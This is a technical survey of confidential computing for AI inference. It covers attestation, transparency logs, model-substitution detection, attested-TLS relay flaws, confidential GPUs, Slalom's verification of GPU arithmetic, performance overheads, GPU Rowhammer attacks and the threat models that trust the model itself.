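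RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) defines five security levels for protecting weights against theft. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the top two, SL4 and SL5, are for models whose theft would be dangerous, and cover attackers from state-sponsored groups to the most capable nation-states. Such attackers may control the host or recruit an administrator, so encrypting the weights in storage isn't enough. RAND strongly recommends confidential computing at both levels, when available.

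RAND sets three conditions for using a TEE to protect model weights. The TEE must include protection against physical attacks. The key that encrypts the weights must be created and stored inside the TEE, which in effect requires the key service to run there too. The TEE's code must be specified in advance, audited and signed, and the audit must confirm that the code doesn't leak the weights. Current server chips struggle to meet the first condition, because neither Intel nor AMD promises that memory reads return the latest data written when an attacker has physical access to the memory bus. A TEE on one of these servers is a useful part of an SL4 or SL5 design but doesn't meet the standard by itself.

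### The measurement covers the loader, not the weights

The enclave program in the reference design is a generic loader. It receives encrypted weights, decrypts them, loads the model and runs it. Because it has no keys or weights of its own, the same loader can run many models.

Two enclaves with the same measurement can hold different models, because the weights arrive after the processor has finished hashing the program. A provider could start the approved loader, point it at a different key service and give it a smaller model. The doctor's laptop would still receive a genuine report with the expected measurement, because the approved loader is running.

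The key service assures the laboratory that only an approved program gets the key to its weights, but it doesn't solve the problem for the doctor, who has no evidence that the enclave ever contacted the service.

The loader can close the gap by hashing the weights after decrypting them and including the result in the signed data:

d = H(pk ‖ n ‖ H(W))

The doctor's laptop needs the expected value of H(W), the hash of the weights W, to recompute d. Alternatively, the builder can put H(W) in the loader and program it to reject weights with any other hash. The measurement then covers the model indirectly, but each new model needs a new build. Both methods depend on the loader's code, so someone has to check that it hashes the weights it actually uses.

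Anyone can download a public model's weights and compute the hash, but the user of a secret model has to take the expected hash from the laboratory. A matching hash then shows that the provider is running the weights the laboratory named and that they haven't changed since the last request, but not how the model behaves.

### From a hash to known software

A measurement looks like a random string of digits. To learn anything from it, the user has to match it to a program that someone has examined.

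In the reference design, the laboratory and provider can share the enclave's source code with each other, or publish it so that users can also check it for leaks. But the server runs a compiled program, and whoever compiles it could add code that isn't in the source. The provider and users can't rule out code that copies prompts if the laboratory builds the enclave, and the laboratory can't rule out code that copies its weights if the provider does. An attacker who breaks into the build machine could add such code without any of them knowing.

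A reproducible build removes the need to trust the builder. One party compiles the program and publishes it, and the others compile the same source and check that they get an identical file. They can then calculate the measurement themselves. Every step must be reproducible, including compiling the code, assembling the container image (a package of the program and its libraries) and converting that image into an enclave. A single timestamp in the output can change the hash. Where a reproducible build isn't possible, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest comparing the compiled program with its source using analysis tools, which takes more judgement than comparing two hashes.

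Even with reproducible builds, a company can publish clean software and run something else for one chosen customer. Public transparency logs address this. An operator can add entries to such a log but can't change or remove them without detection. Apple uses one for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests its devices can't process themselves. According to the security blog Unmitigated Risk, Apple publishes every production build to the log, and users' devices communicate only with servers whose attested measurements match an entry. To run a version that spies on one user, Apple would have to add it to the public log, though someone would still have to examine the entry and understand the software to detect the spying.

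The inference provider Tinfoil uses Sigstore, a public log for software, in a similar way. Tinfoil's client checks the hardware's signature and then compares the code measurement with the log.

Meta built Private Processing to run AI features for WhatsApp, such as message summaries, without being able to read the messages. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) explains that the phone connects through another company's relay, which hides the phone's internet address from Meta. The phone then sets up an encrypted session with a TEE and checks the TEE's measurements against a third party's log. PPC Land's *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box* reports that Cloudflare runs the log.

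Meta's auditors found weaknesses in this chain of evidence. One high-severity finding by the security company Trail of Bits was that outsiders couldn't reproduce the virtual machine images. They could see in the log that Meta had approved a measurement, but couldn't rebuild the image from source to find out what it contained. Another high-severity finding was that the software running the language models didn't verify the GPU's attestation. The audit also noted that the log relied on a single honest party. NCC Group (2025) reviewed the service and judged targeted attacks on individual users infeasible, assuming that Meta doesn't collude with a third party such as Cloudflare. Relying on two companies not to collude is better for users than trusting Meta alone, but it isn't a cryptographic guarantee.

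### When the provider serves a cheaper model

A provider that charges for a large model and runs a smaller one violates integrity, even if it keeps every prompt confidential. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists the possible substitutes: a smaller model from the same family, a model from a different family, a version retrained for another purpose, or a quantized version. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, which saves memory and computing time but can change the answers.

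Customers who see only the answers have to look for statistical differences. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tested whether an auditor could detect a 4-bit version of a small Qwen3 model in place of the 16-bit version. It estimates the number of queries needed as

m = ln(1/δ) / (εq)

where ε is the share of requests that the provider diverts to the substitute, q is the chance that a substituted answer gives itself away, and δ is the accepted chance of missing the substitution. With a prompt that allowed many different answers, q was 0.42. If the provider diverts one request in ten, about 72 queries are enough for a δ of roughly 5%. With a more predictable prompt, q fell to 0.06, barely above the test's false-alarm rate of about 0.05, and the auditor couldn't reliably detect the change. The results also varied from model to model.

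Honest providers run the same model in different ways, which makes substitution harder to detect. *API-TAIL* (2026) treats this variation as legitimate and tries to detect partial substitution from the returned text alone. Substitution is hardest to detect when its share is small, but even a small share saves the provider money. The method's chance of wrongly flagging any honest endpoint in the evaluation must be at most 10%. A flag could tell an auditor where to look more closely, but a customer would need better evidence before accusing a provider of fraud.

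Attestation can show whether a provider has substituted a quantized model on a single connection, without any statistics, if the report includes a hash of the weights. A quantized file contains different bytes, so its hash won't match the original's. The auditor also has to check the loader, since a program could load the correct weights and then reduce their precision. The main obstacle is that the provider has to run the model in a TEE and publish enough information for customers to check it. Statistical tests of the model's output don't need the provider's cooperation, and they remain the only option for most existing services.

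### Attested TLS and the wrong machine

These checks don't protect the prompt if the laptop verifies one machine and sends the prompt to another. Many systems try to prevent this with attested TLS, which adds the TEE's signed report to TLS, the protocol that encrypts ordinary web connections. The report is often inside the server's certificate. A TLS connection starts with a handshake, in which the client and server compute a shared secret. They use this secret to derive a key for the rest of the handshake, and then keys for application data such as the prompt.

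Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and several colleagues published two findings about this method in 2026. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) blends them, but they involve different weaknesses.

*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) examines Intel's RA-TLS and a proposed internet standard, both of which replace the server's usual certificate with attestation evidence. The client learns which software is running but not whose server it is, so an attacker on the network can divert the connection to any TEE running the same software. This does little harm if every TEE is sound. But an attacker with the attestation key of any one machine can divert connections to that machine and read confidential data, according to *RATS Security Considerations* (2026), a draft from the internet standards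 body IETF. Users can therefore be at risk from a compromised server elsewhere, even if their own provider guards its servers well.

The other finding concerns relay attacks, in which the attacker passes off a genuine TEE's report as its own. Sardar, Viacheslav Dubeyko and Jean-Marie Jacquet analysed seven ways of binding a report to a TLS connection, using ProVerif, a tool that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for possible attacks. All seven allowed relay attacks, even though the team started with a version of the protocol that already prevented diversion (Sardar, 2026, *Intra-handshake Attestation Considered Harmful*).

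Sardar distinguishes three levels of binding. Level 1 ties the report to the shared secret, level 2 to the key that encrypts the handshake, and level 3 to the key that encrypts the client's application data.

| What the report is bound to | Systems listed as using it | Highest level reached |
|---|---|---|
| Client's TLS nonce | Meta's Private Processing | None |
| Client's attestation nonce | None | None |
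| Early exporter, a value TLS derives early in the handshake | None | 1 |
| Server's public key | None | None |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | None | 1 |
| Attestation nonce and server's public key | Cocos AI, Edgeless Systems' Contrast, a Confidential Computing Consortium project | None |
| Attestation nonce, early exporter and server's public key | A draft internet standard | 1 |

A report bound only to a nonce is the easiest to misuse. The attacker receives the client's nonce, forwards it to a genuine TEE, and returns the TEE's report to the client as if it were the attacker's own. The nonce and measurement are both correct, but the report doesn't include the server's key, so nothing in it shows that the client is sharing a secret with the attacker. Checking the measurement against a public log doesn't help, because the report does describe approved software.

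Including the public key, as Cocos AI does, makes the attack harder because the attacker must also obtain the matching private key from the TEE. Miladinovic and colleagues accept the finding but point out that their connections are secure as long as this key never leaks. An attacker who could take a new key from a TEE's memory during a handshake could probably read the prompt there too, so the relay adds little against that machine. The relay matters more when the attacker has a vulnerable TEE somewhere else. According to a September 2026 vulnerability listing from OffSeq, a threat-intelligence service, versions of Contrast older than 1.16.0 accepted a valid report from any machine, so an attacker who could intercept traffic and had broken one TEE could impersonate the real service.

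The vendors have responded unevenly. Cocos AI announced the problem in February 2026 and published a security advisory in March. The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail* lists Cocos AI versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2. In July, the Consortium's project closed its code repository, the draft standard was withdrawn, and Edgeless Systems issued an advisory. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) lists Meta's system as vulnerable under the same CVE record, but its timeline of vendor acknowledgements includes none from Meta. Trail of Bits had not found the relay attack in its audit, which did not use formal methods, according to Miladinovic and colleagues.

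Anjuna's *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* argues that the researchers broke a particular protocol construction, not the hardware or remote attestation itself. Anjuna sells confidential computing products, but the distinction is sound because the chip's signature remains valid in a relay attack. The fault is in how the client decides which connection the signature applies to.

Sardar's team proposed a change to the handshake that reaches level 2. The change still doesn't tie the report to the key that protects the prompt, and Sardar doubts that attestation during the handshake can ever do so without further assumptions. He recommends attestation after the handshake, when both sides have their final keys, and believes it can reach level 3. The client must then hold back the prompt until it has checked the report. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*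 (2026) presents TLSLatch, which blocks outgoing data until verification succeeds and works with existing applications and TLS libraries.

Other proposals try to protect the private key or identify the machine. Kolga and Albers (2026), in *Why Your RA-TLS Private Key Is the Weakest Link*, propose protecting the key with an SVSM, a small trusted program that runs inside an AMD confidential virtual machine with more privilege than the guest operating system. *TEE Anchor* (2026) adds proof that the server belongs to a particular organisation, so a client can reject a machine that an attacker holds. For Private Processing, NCC Group judged hardware attacks infeasible as long as the transparency logs include device identifiers. Identifying the machine helps protect against diversion and relay attacks from outside, but the user must then rely on the server's owner to keep attackers away from the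 hardware.

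## Running a neural network under protection

Neural networks spend most of their time multiplying large matrices, which a GPU does far faster than an ordinary processor. Early SGX enclaves could protect only about 100 MB of memory and could not use a GPU securely. Researchers therefore either put whole networks inside an enclave and accepted slower computation, or split the work between an enclave and an unprotected GPU. NVIDIA later built a confidential mode into the GPU. Large language models now run in that mode, and the loss of speed ranges from almost nothing to more than a third, depending mainly on the software.

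### Neural networks in early enclaves

*Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) measured the problem on VGG16, an image classifier whose roughly 550 MB of weights required constant swapping. Running the network on several threads inside the enclave gave no noticeable speed-up, and an unprotected GPU was at least 50 times faster. Enclave code also can't use most operating system features, including device drivers. This makes it hard to move a large framework such as TensorFlow inside, so Tramèr and Boneh wrote their own small library.

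Several systems ran the whole network in a TEE despite the slowdown. Ohrimenko and colleagues (2016) did so for machine learning on data from several parties, Chiron (2018) for machine learning sold as a cloud service, and MLCapsule (2018) for a provider's model running on the customer's own computer.

Newer server processors have removed the memory limit. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, ran complete Llama 2 language models in SGX and TDX on Intel server chips with built-in circuits for matrix arithmetic. With a batch size of six, the version with seven billion weights lost about 5% to 6% of its throughput in SGX and 6% to 11% in TDX. On a machine with two processors, the overhead of SGX reached 230%, mainly because SGX presents all memory as one pool, which prevents a program from keeping its data close to the processor that needs it.

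Running a small model on a CPU alone can be cheaper than using a GPU. Chrapek and colleagues found that, at small batch sizes, generating text on a confidential GPU cost up to twice as much as on a TDX machine without one. The TDX machine's cost advantage disappeared at a batch size of 128. Larger models and busier services need the GPU.

### Checking an untrusted GPU's arithmetic

Slalom splits the work between an enclave and an ordinary GPU in the same machine. Each linear layer of a network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, and Slalom sends these multiplications to the GPU. The enclave runs the simple nonlinear steps between the layers, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. These steps took only about 1.5% of VGG16's computing time on one processor thread. Since the host controls the GPU, the enclave has to check every result the GPU returns.

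Let X be a layer's input, W its weights and Y the result from the GPU. The enclave needs to know whether Y = XW without doing the multiplication itself. It uses a test that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977:

1. Draw a random vector s and keep it secret.
2. Compute Ys.
3. Compute Ws, then X(Ws).
4. Accept Y if the two answers are equal.

Multiplying two n × n matrices in the ordinary way takes n<sup>3</sup> multiplications. The test instead multiplies a matrix by a vector three times, which takes 3n<sup>2</sup> multiplications. For n = 1,000, that is three million instead of a billion. The real saving is smaller, partly because the enclave still has to read all three matrices from memory. Tramèr and Boneh found that checking a result in SGX was four to eight times faster than computing it, for matrices with up to 2,048 rows.

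For example, suppose X has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and W has the rows (2, 0) and (1, 3). The enclave draws s = (5, 2). It computes Ws = (10, 11) and X(Ws) = (32, 74).

| | Honest result | Altered result |
|---|---|---|
| Rows of Y | (4, 6) and (10, 12) | (4, 6) and (10, 13) |
| Ys | (32, 74) | (32, 76) |
| X(Ws) | (32, 74) | (32, 74) |
| Decision | Accept | Reject |

A correct result always passes, but a wrong one can pass by luck. If the host changed the second row to (12, 7), Ys would still be (32, 74), because the two errors cancel for this s. A host that knew s could deliberately choose errors that cancel, so the enclave must keep s secret.

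If the enclave draws each entry of s from a set S, a wrong Y passes the test with a chance of at most 1/|S|, where |S| is the number of values in the set. This is because a wrong Y makes at least one entry of Y − XW nonzero. Once the other entries of s are fixed, at most one value of the entry that multiplies this error makes the errors in that row cancel. Repeating the test k times with fresh vectors reduces the bound to 1/|S|<sup>k</sup>. Slalom draws from about a million values and tests each layer twice, so the host has less than a one in 22 billion chance of getting a wrong answer through a 50-layer network. The method needs whole numbers, so Slalom rounds the weights and inputs, which lowered accuracy by less than 0.5% on the networks tested.

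The weights don't change between requests, so the enclave can compute Ws once and reuse it. It then no longer needs W for the check. For VGG16, this cut the model's memory requirement from 550 MB to 36 MB, which fits in an early enclave.

Slalom adds a random mask to each input to hide the user's data from the GPU, which the test alone doesn't do. Suppose the input is 5 and the weight is 3. The enclave has already drawn a mask of 8 and computed 3 × 8 = 24. It sends 5 + 8 = 13 to the GPU, which returns 3 × 13 = 39, and the enclave subtracts 24 to get 3 × 5 = 15. Each mask is safe to use only once, so the enclave has to prepare a supply in advance.

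Tramèr and Boneh compared Slalom with running the whole network in the enclave, using a desktop Intel processor and an NVIDIA TITAN XP. VGG16 ran up to 20.3 times faster with checking alone, and 10.7 times faster with both checking and masking. The standard version of MobileNet ran only 3.6 times faster with checking, because its designers had already reduced the arithmetic in each layer.

Slalom leaves the weights visible to the host, so it doesn't suit a laboratory worried about weight theft. It is also harder to apply to language models, because their attention layers multiply pairs of matrices that both depend on the prompt. The enclave therefore can't prepare masks and products in advance.

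Freivalds' test checks that the GPU multiplied by the enclave's weights, but not whether those weights are good. If someone had changed the 3 in the example's W to 300 before the enclave loaded it, a GPU that multiplied correctly would return a different Y, and that Y would pass. The test would also pass if the weights contained a backdoor, which is behaviour trained into a model that appears only when a particular trigger is present.

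### Inside a confidential GPU

NVIDIA introduced the first commercial confidential GPU, the H100, as part of its Hopper generation. The GPU can't protect a workload alone. It works with a confidential virtual machine, such as one running under TDX or SEV-SNP, which holds the serving software and the NVIDIA driver. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed the H100's design from patents, open-source drivers and experiments, because NVIDIA has published few details. The GPU starts in four stages:

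1. Small security processors on the GPU check NVIDIA's signature on each piece of firmware before running it.
2. The driver and the GPU agree on a shared secret. They derive separate keys from it for different kinds of traffic and for each direction.
3. The GPU turns on a firewall that blocks the host from protected GPU memory and from most of the GPU's control registers.
4. Software in the virtual machine asks the GPU for a signed report and checks it before allowing the GPU to accept work.

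NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into each GPU during manufacture. The GPU derives a second key from a built-in secret and the measurements of its firmware, which it uses to sign its report. The virtual machine checks this report the same way as a CPU's, using NVIDIA's root key and published list of measurements.

Gu and colleagues describe one-way authentication, in which the virtual machine checks the GPU and the remote user checks the virtual machine through the CPU's report. A user who checks only that report relies on the measured software to check the GPU, so it mattered that Meta's software had skipped this step.

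To test the firewall, the team read all 16 MB of the H100's register space from the host. In confidential mode, 99.78% of the reads returned zero, but 1,042 locations still returned data. NVIDIA hasn't documented what most of those locations do.

#### From the virtual machine to the GPU

The GPU can't read the confidential virtual machine's private memory, so the two exchange data through a staging buffer in ordinary memory, which the host can also read. The virtual machine turns the doctor's letter into tokens, encrypts them with a session key, and puts them in the buffer. The GPU fetches the ciphertext, checks that nobody has altered it, and decrypts it into protected GPU memory. The summary's tokens return the same way. Both sides advance a counter with every transfer and include it in the encryption, so the host can't replay an old message.

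Gu and colleagues found that the driver encrypts the contents of its commands to the GPU but not their headers, so the host can see when the driver issues commands and might be able to reorder, repeat or drop some of them. The time taken by larger transfers also revealed their size. The team reported these findings to NVIDIA. It couldn't fully examine the path for weights, prompts and GPU programs, because NVIDIA's closed-source CUDA software manages it.

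#### Encrypted memory and isolated memory

The H100 does not encrypt its main memory. The memory chips sit in the same package as the processor, and the GPU relies on its firewall to block the host's access to them. To read the chips directly, an attacker would have to open the package and probe it while the GPU was running, an attack that the H100's threat model excludes.

Published accounts disagree on whether Blackwell, the next generation, encrypts GPU memory. Chrapek and colleagues state that it does, and so does *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, which measured speed and did not audit security. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, describe the memory as firewalled and unencrypted, but they cite Gu and colleagues, whose experiments used an H100. A buyer who needs encrypted GPU memory would have to confirm with NVIDIA that the exact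 chip provides it.

#### Several GPUs

A large model needs several GPUs, which exchange intermediate results over a fast link called NVLink. Early H100 software allowed only one GPU per confidential virtual machine. A later mode, Protected PCIe, allows several but leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted, relying instead on giving the whole group of connected GPUs to one customer.

Blackwell encrypts NVLink traffic. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance* found that this reduced bandwidth by 10% to 18% and made small writes between GPUs about four times slower. Customers can also share a machine. Yin and Wang ran two confidential virtual machines, each with two GPUs, at once on an eight-GPU B300 server, and neither could see the other's GPUs. But the provider's software still sets up the connections between GPUs, and the customer's attestation doesn't cover that software or its routing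 tables.

#### Native support and an ordinary GPU

Before the H100, researchers tried to protect GPUs in other ways. Graviton changed the GPU's command processor, but its designers could test it only in emulation because NVIDIA's hardware is proprietary. SAGE used an SGX enclave to check the software on an unmodified GPU, and Honeycomb analysed GPU programs before letting them run. The table compares the three main arrangements, assuming the hardware works as intended.

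| | CPU TEE without a GPU | CPU TEE with an ordinary GPU, using Slalom | Confidential virtual machine and GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the host read the prompt? | No | No, if the enclave masks it | No |
| Can the host read the weights? | No | Yes | No |
| Does anything check the GPU's arithmetic? | No GPU | Yes, in every linear layer | No |
| What must work correctly? | CPU and protected software | CPU and protected software | CPU, protected software, GPU and its firmware |

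A confidential GPU runs existing programs unchanged and hides the weights as well as the prompt, but the user has to trust a second chip maker and a large amount of firmware that outsiders can't inspect. With Slalom, the user doesn't have to trust the GPU.

### The cost in speed

The main tests from 2025 used the H100, and those from 2026 used Blackwell GPUs. In *Mind the Trust Gap*, Biderman, Narayan and Ré built a private chat system on a confidential H100 and timed models of three sizes. The table includes their results. "Load" means the batch size or the number of requests served at once.

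| Model | GPUs | Load | Loss of speed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 1 H100 | Various | 4.4% to 7.5% | Chrapek and colleagues |
| 3-billion-weight models | 1 H100 | 4 to 16 | About 28.5% | Biderman and colleagues |
| 8-billion-weight models | 1 H100 | 4 to 16 | About 4.6% | Biderman and colleagues |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 1 B300 | 128 | 26% | Yin and Wang |
| Qwen3-8B, standard software | 1 B200 | 64 | 38.9% | *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance* |
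| Qwen2.5-72B, patched software | 1 B200 | 1 to 32 | Under 1% | *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance* |
| MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion weights, patched software | 4 B200 | 32 | 1.5% | *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance* |
| MiniMax-M2.7, patched software | 8 B200 | 32 | 3.6% | *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance* |

Protection hardly slows the GPU's arithmetic. On a B300, Yin and Wang measured matrix multiplication at 99.8% of its normal speed. The delay comes from traffic between the virtual machine and the GPU, so it depends on how often the software transfers data between them. It also takes up a larger share of the time on a faster GPU, because the transfers don't speed up with the rest of the work. With the same software and workload, the loss was 26% on the B300 and about 10% on the slower RTX Pro 6000.

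The two 2026 papers attribute the slowdown to different kinds of crossing. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance* found that each piece of work sent to the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. One Qwen model needed about 185 of these submissions to produce each round of tokens, which added about 2.2 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.5. Bundling the submissions removes most of the delay. Yin and Wang traced nearly all of the slowdown in their own test to 1,138 small copies, each about 44 times slower than normal, and ruled out submissions as the cause. The papers used different models and software settings, so both explanations may be right.

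Some of the loss comes from a time-saving feature of the serving program vLLM, which normally copies one step's results back from the GPU while it prepares the next step. In confidential mode, the copies have to wait for one another, so trying to overlap them wastes time. When Yin and Wang turned the feature off, throughput for Qwen3.6-27B rose from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second, compared with 4,522 without protection. This cut the loss from about 21% to 9%.

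The overhead varies between services. On eight B200s, the loss for MiniMax-M2.7 rose to about 14% when answers were only 256 tokens long, a plausible length for the doctor's summary. The effect of batch size is unclear. Chrapek and colleagues found that larger batches reduced the overhead on the H100, while Biderman and colleagues found that it increased significantly at batch sizes of 32 and above. Biderman and colleagues' system also took two to six seconds to check attestation at the start of each chat. Both 2026 papers come from companies that sell confidential computing, and Yin and Wang's main figures are single runs. The very low figures are best read as what a well-tuned system can achieve.

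### Cohere's Model Vault

Cohere's Model Vault runs the company's models on machines dedicated to one customer. On 16 September 2026, Cohere added a tier that combines a TDX or SEV-SNP virtual machine with NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode, at no extra charge. According to Kerner, the prompt stays encrypted until it enters the protected environment, and only the customer can decrypt the reply. Cohere has registered the expected measurements of its hardware and software with Intel's Trust Authority, which compares them with the virtual machine's evidence at startup.

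Manoj Govindassamy, Cohere's director of serving inference, said that every inference returns an attestation report, but Kerner found it unclear whether verification happens on every request or only at startup. A startup check alone wouldn't show that a later prompt reached the machine that passed the check.

Cohere also plans to publish its serving software so that auditors can look for code that logs or leaks data. Until then, customers can match the measurement but can't read the source code behind it.

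Govindassamy's assurance that no one can see customer data is broader than what NVIDIA, the chip maker, claims. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists risks that a confidential virtual machine with a GPU doesn't protect against, including flaws in the inference code, an application that logs prompts, side channels (indirect clues such as timing) and physical attacks.

### When a weight changes in GPU memory

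An attacker can ruin a model without reading it or replacing its file. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses one row of a memory chip so rapidly that neighbouring rows lose charge and some of their bits flip. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated the first such attack on a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA A6000, and produced eight bit flips across four sections of its memory.

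A single flip can be enough because of how computers store weights. A common 16-bit format uses five bits for an exponent, which sets the size of the number. Flipping the highest of these bits from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by 2<sup>16</sup>, or 65,536. A weight of 0.01 becomes about 655, and the error spreads through every later layer. Lin and colleagues attacked five image classifiers this way. Each lost 56 to 80 percentage points of accuracy and ended below 1%.

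Neither the startup measurement nor a hash of the weights taken at loading would reveal such an attack, so protecting the model's integrity also requires protecting GPU memory while the model runs.

GPUHammer worked only if the attacker could run code on the same GPU as the victim and error-correcting code (ECC) was off. ECC stores extra bits that let the memory repair a single flipped bit. NVIDIA responded by recommending that customers turn ECC on. Lin and colleagues say this can slow the A6000 by up to 10% and uses 6.25% of its memory. They saw no flips on an A100, which has a different type of memory, and expect the H100's built-in error correction to hide single flips. They warn that future attacks could flip several bits at once and get past this correction. TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* reports that broadly the same group later published two more attacks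 on NVIDIA GPUs in 2026, GPUBreach and GPUThor.

Confidential mode probably prevents GPUHammer as published, because it assigns each GPU to a single confidential virtual machine, so another customer can't run code beside the victim's model. That conclusion is inferred from the design, since the GPUs that Lin and colleagues tested all predate confidential mode. The firewall wouldn't stop the bit flip, because hammering changes a weight without writing to it. An intruder who got into the virtual machine through a flaw in the serving software could run code on the GPU, and error correction would then be the main defence.

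If error correction failed to fix a flipped weight and the flip changed a layer's output, Slalom would almost certainly detect it. Its enclave checks the output with Freivalds' test, using Ws computed from its own copy of the weights. A confidential GPU has no equivalent check and would return the wrong answer over an encrypted connection.

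## Why the threat model distrusts the cloud's software and trusts the AI

The protections described so far guard against the host and other parties outside the TEE. They don't check whether the program or model inside is safe to rely on. This is partly because TEEs grew out of research on rented computers, where customers trusted the programs they brought but not the cloud company. Papers on confidential AI adopted the same threat model, although many people who use an AI model didn't choose it and can't inspect it.

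### From protecting the machine to protecting the customer

Operating systems have traditionally protected themselves from the programs they run. Reshetova and Bilbao's *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization* describes the attackers Linux developers historically considered: ordinary programs on the machine, and a limited set of outsiders who could reach the kernel through a network or a hardware port such as USB. Cloud companies adopted the same model. On an ordinary cloud server, the hypervisor protects the provider's software from customers' virtual machines, but customers' data has no protection from the hypervisor.

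In 2014, Baumann, Peinado and Hunt at Microsoft tried to close this gap with a prototype called Haven. Their paper, *Shielding applications from an untrusted cloud with Haven*, listed everyone a cloud customer had to trust: the provider's software, its administrators, anyone with physical access to the machines, including cleaners and security guards, and law enforcement wherever the provider might keep a copy of the data. Existing remedies covered only part of this list. Companies could store keys in tamper-resistant devices, but their servers still had to decrypt the data to work on it. Researchers had also built hypervisors that protected an application from a malicious operating system, but these didn't help if the cloud provider controlled the hypervisor.

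Baumann and colleagues compared their goal for Haven to a company locking its own computer in a rented cage in a shared data centre. The building's owner supplies power, cooling and a network connection, and can cut them off, but can't read what is on the computer. Haven was meant to give customers roughly the same level of trust on a machine the provider owns.

The researchers called this "shielded execution" and defined it by two guarantees. First, the rest of the system can observe the program's inputs and outputs but none of its intermediate states. Second, the rest of the system can't affect the program's behaviour except by refusing to run it or withholding resources, so if the program finishes, its output matches that of a correct run on a reference machine.

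The second guarantee does not cover the quality of the program. A billing program that miscalculates tax would do the same on the customer's own computer, so the wrong bill satisfies the guarantee. The slides for *Haven* (2014) give the goal as running unmodified applications, "bugs and all".

In Haven's threat model, the attacker controls all of the provider's software and all of the hardware outside the processor's package. Baumann and colleagues assumed that the processor worked correctly and excluded side channels. The enclave contained the customer's application and a version of Windows 8 rebuilt as a library operating system, with millions of lines of code. The researchers accepted that this code would contain bugs but assumed it wasn't malicious, because the customer controlled it and could test or inspect it beforehand.

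That was a sensible assumption for the programs they tested, the database SQL Server and the web server Apache. A company that moves its database to the cloud already relies on the database, and wants to avoid relying on the cloud company too.

### The industry's definition

The Confidential Computing Consortium's white paper defines confidential computing for the industry as protecting data in use by doing the computation in a hardware-based TEE that supports attestation. The TEE must provide some level of assurance that unauthorised parties can't view or change the data, or change the code.

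The word "unauthorised" defines most of the threat model. The white paper's examples of unauthorised parties are other applications on the host, the host's operating system and hypervisor, system administrators, service providers, the owner of the infrastructure, and anyone else with physical access. All are outside the TEE. A harmful program that its owner deliberately loads breaks none of the three properties, because nobody unauthorised has changed it.

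The technology has the modest stated goal of making it no longer "economically or logically viable" for a machine's operator, or someone who has broken into the machine, to reach the data and code during execution. The Consortium acknowledges that absolute security doesn't exist and that governments and some academic researchers may accept costs that deter other attackers. It presents the narrow goal as a benefit because designers who worry less about the host can concentrate on other parts of their systems.

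The Consortium also relies on application developers. Its guarantee of confidentiality assumes that no exploitable side channel exists, and the Consortium makes chip makers, other vendors and developers jointly responsible for ensuring this. For example, some encryption code performs an extra addition for every 1 in a secret key, so an attacker who measures the processor's power use could work out the key. A developer can prevent this by adding a dummy addition for every 0, which the hardware wouldn't do automatically.

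### What papers on AI trust

Early work on AI security already treated the host and the model's inputs as separate problems. *A Berkeley View of Systems Challenges for AI* (Stoica, Song and colleagues, 2017) includes "secure enclaves" and "adversarial learning" among its nine proposed research topics. In discussing enclaves, the researchers considered malicious code elsewhere on the machine and wrote that the developer must trust all the software inside the enclave. In discussing adversarial learning, they described two attacks that need no access to the host. In an evasion attack, someone alters an input so that the model misreads it. For example, a stop sign might be changed slightly so that a self-driving car sees a yield sign. They wrote that no effective protection against evasion attacks existed at the time. In a data poisoning attack, someone puts bad examples into the training data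 so that the model learns the wrong behaviour.

An enclave would not have made the car stop at the sign, because the car's computer could run the correct program on the exact image from the camera, produce a valid attestation, and still drive through the junction.

*Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning in Untrusted Clouds Made Simple* (Lee, Kuvaiskii and colleagues, 2020) treats the machine-learning application, SGX and the Graphene library operating system as trusted, and the cloud provider, its operating system and its hypervisor as untrusted. The method runs an unmodified PyTorch program inside an enclave. The user encrypts the model and the input with her own key, then releases the key from a machine on her own premises after checking the attestation.

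The assumption fits this example well because the same person supplies the model and the data, but it fits some of the paper's other suggested uses less well. In one, a company collects drivers' GPS positions to predict traffic and promises never to disclose them. The drivers didn't write the application, and an application that leaked their positions would be just as well protected from the cloud provider. Lee and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that privacy depends on implementing the machine-learning algorithms carefully.

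Apache Teaclave's *Threat Model* describes an open-source platform that assumes less trust between companies. In its example, a small business rents a server from company A, an image-classification model from company B and the software to run the model from company C. With the strongest settings, the business's images should remain confidential even if it trusts none of the three. This promise covers only confidentiality, so company B could still supply a model that classifies the images wrongly.

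The threat model in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's paper assumes that the attacker completely controls every machine and network outside the TEE. For confidentiality, the model's owner, the user and the service provider each treat the other two as attackers. The paper calls risks "systemic" if they come from the components a system relies on, such as flaws in the chip, and "introduced" if they come from how engineers build the system, such as bugs in the enclave's program or unnecessary libraries inside it.

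The paper therefore doesn't assume the enclave's program is trustworthy, and recommends letting all three parties audit its source code. But it treats the model's weights as a secret that someone might steal, and its list of risks doesn't include harmful behaviour by the model. This is consistent with the paper's stated focus on confidentiality during inference. It leaves the user able to inspect the short program that loads the model but not the model itself, because keeping the weights secret is one of the system's purposes.

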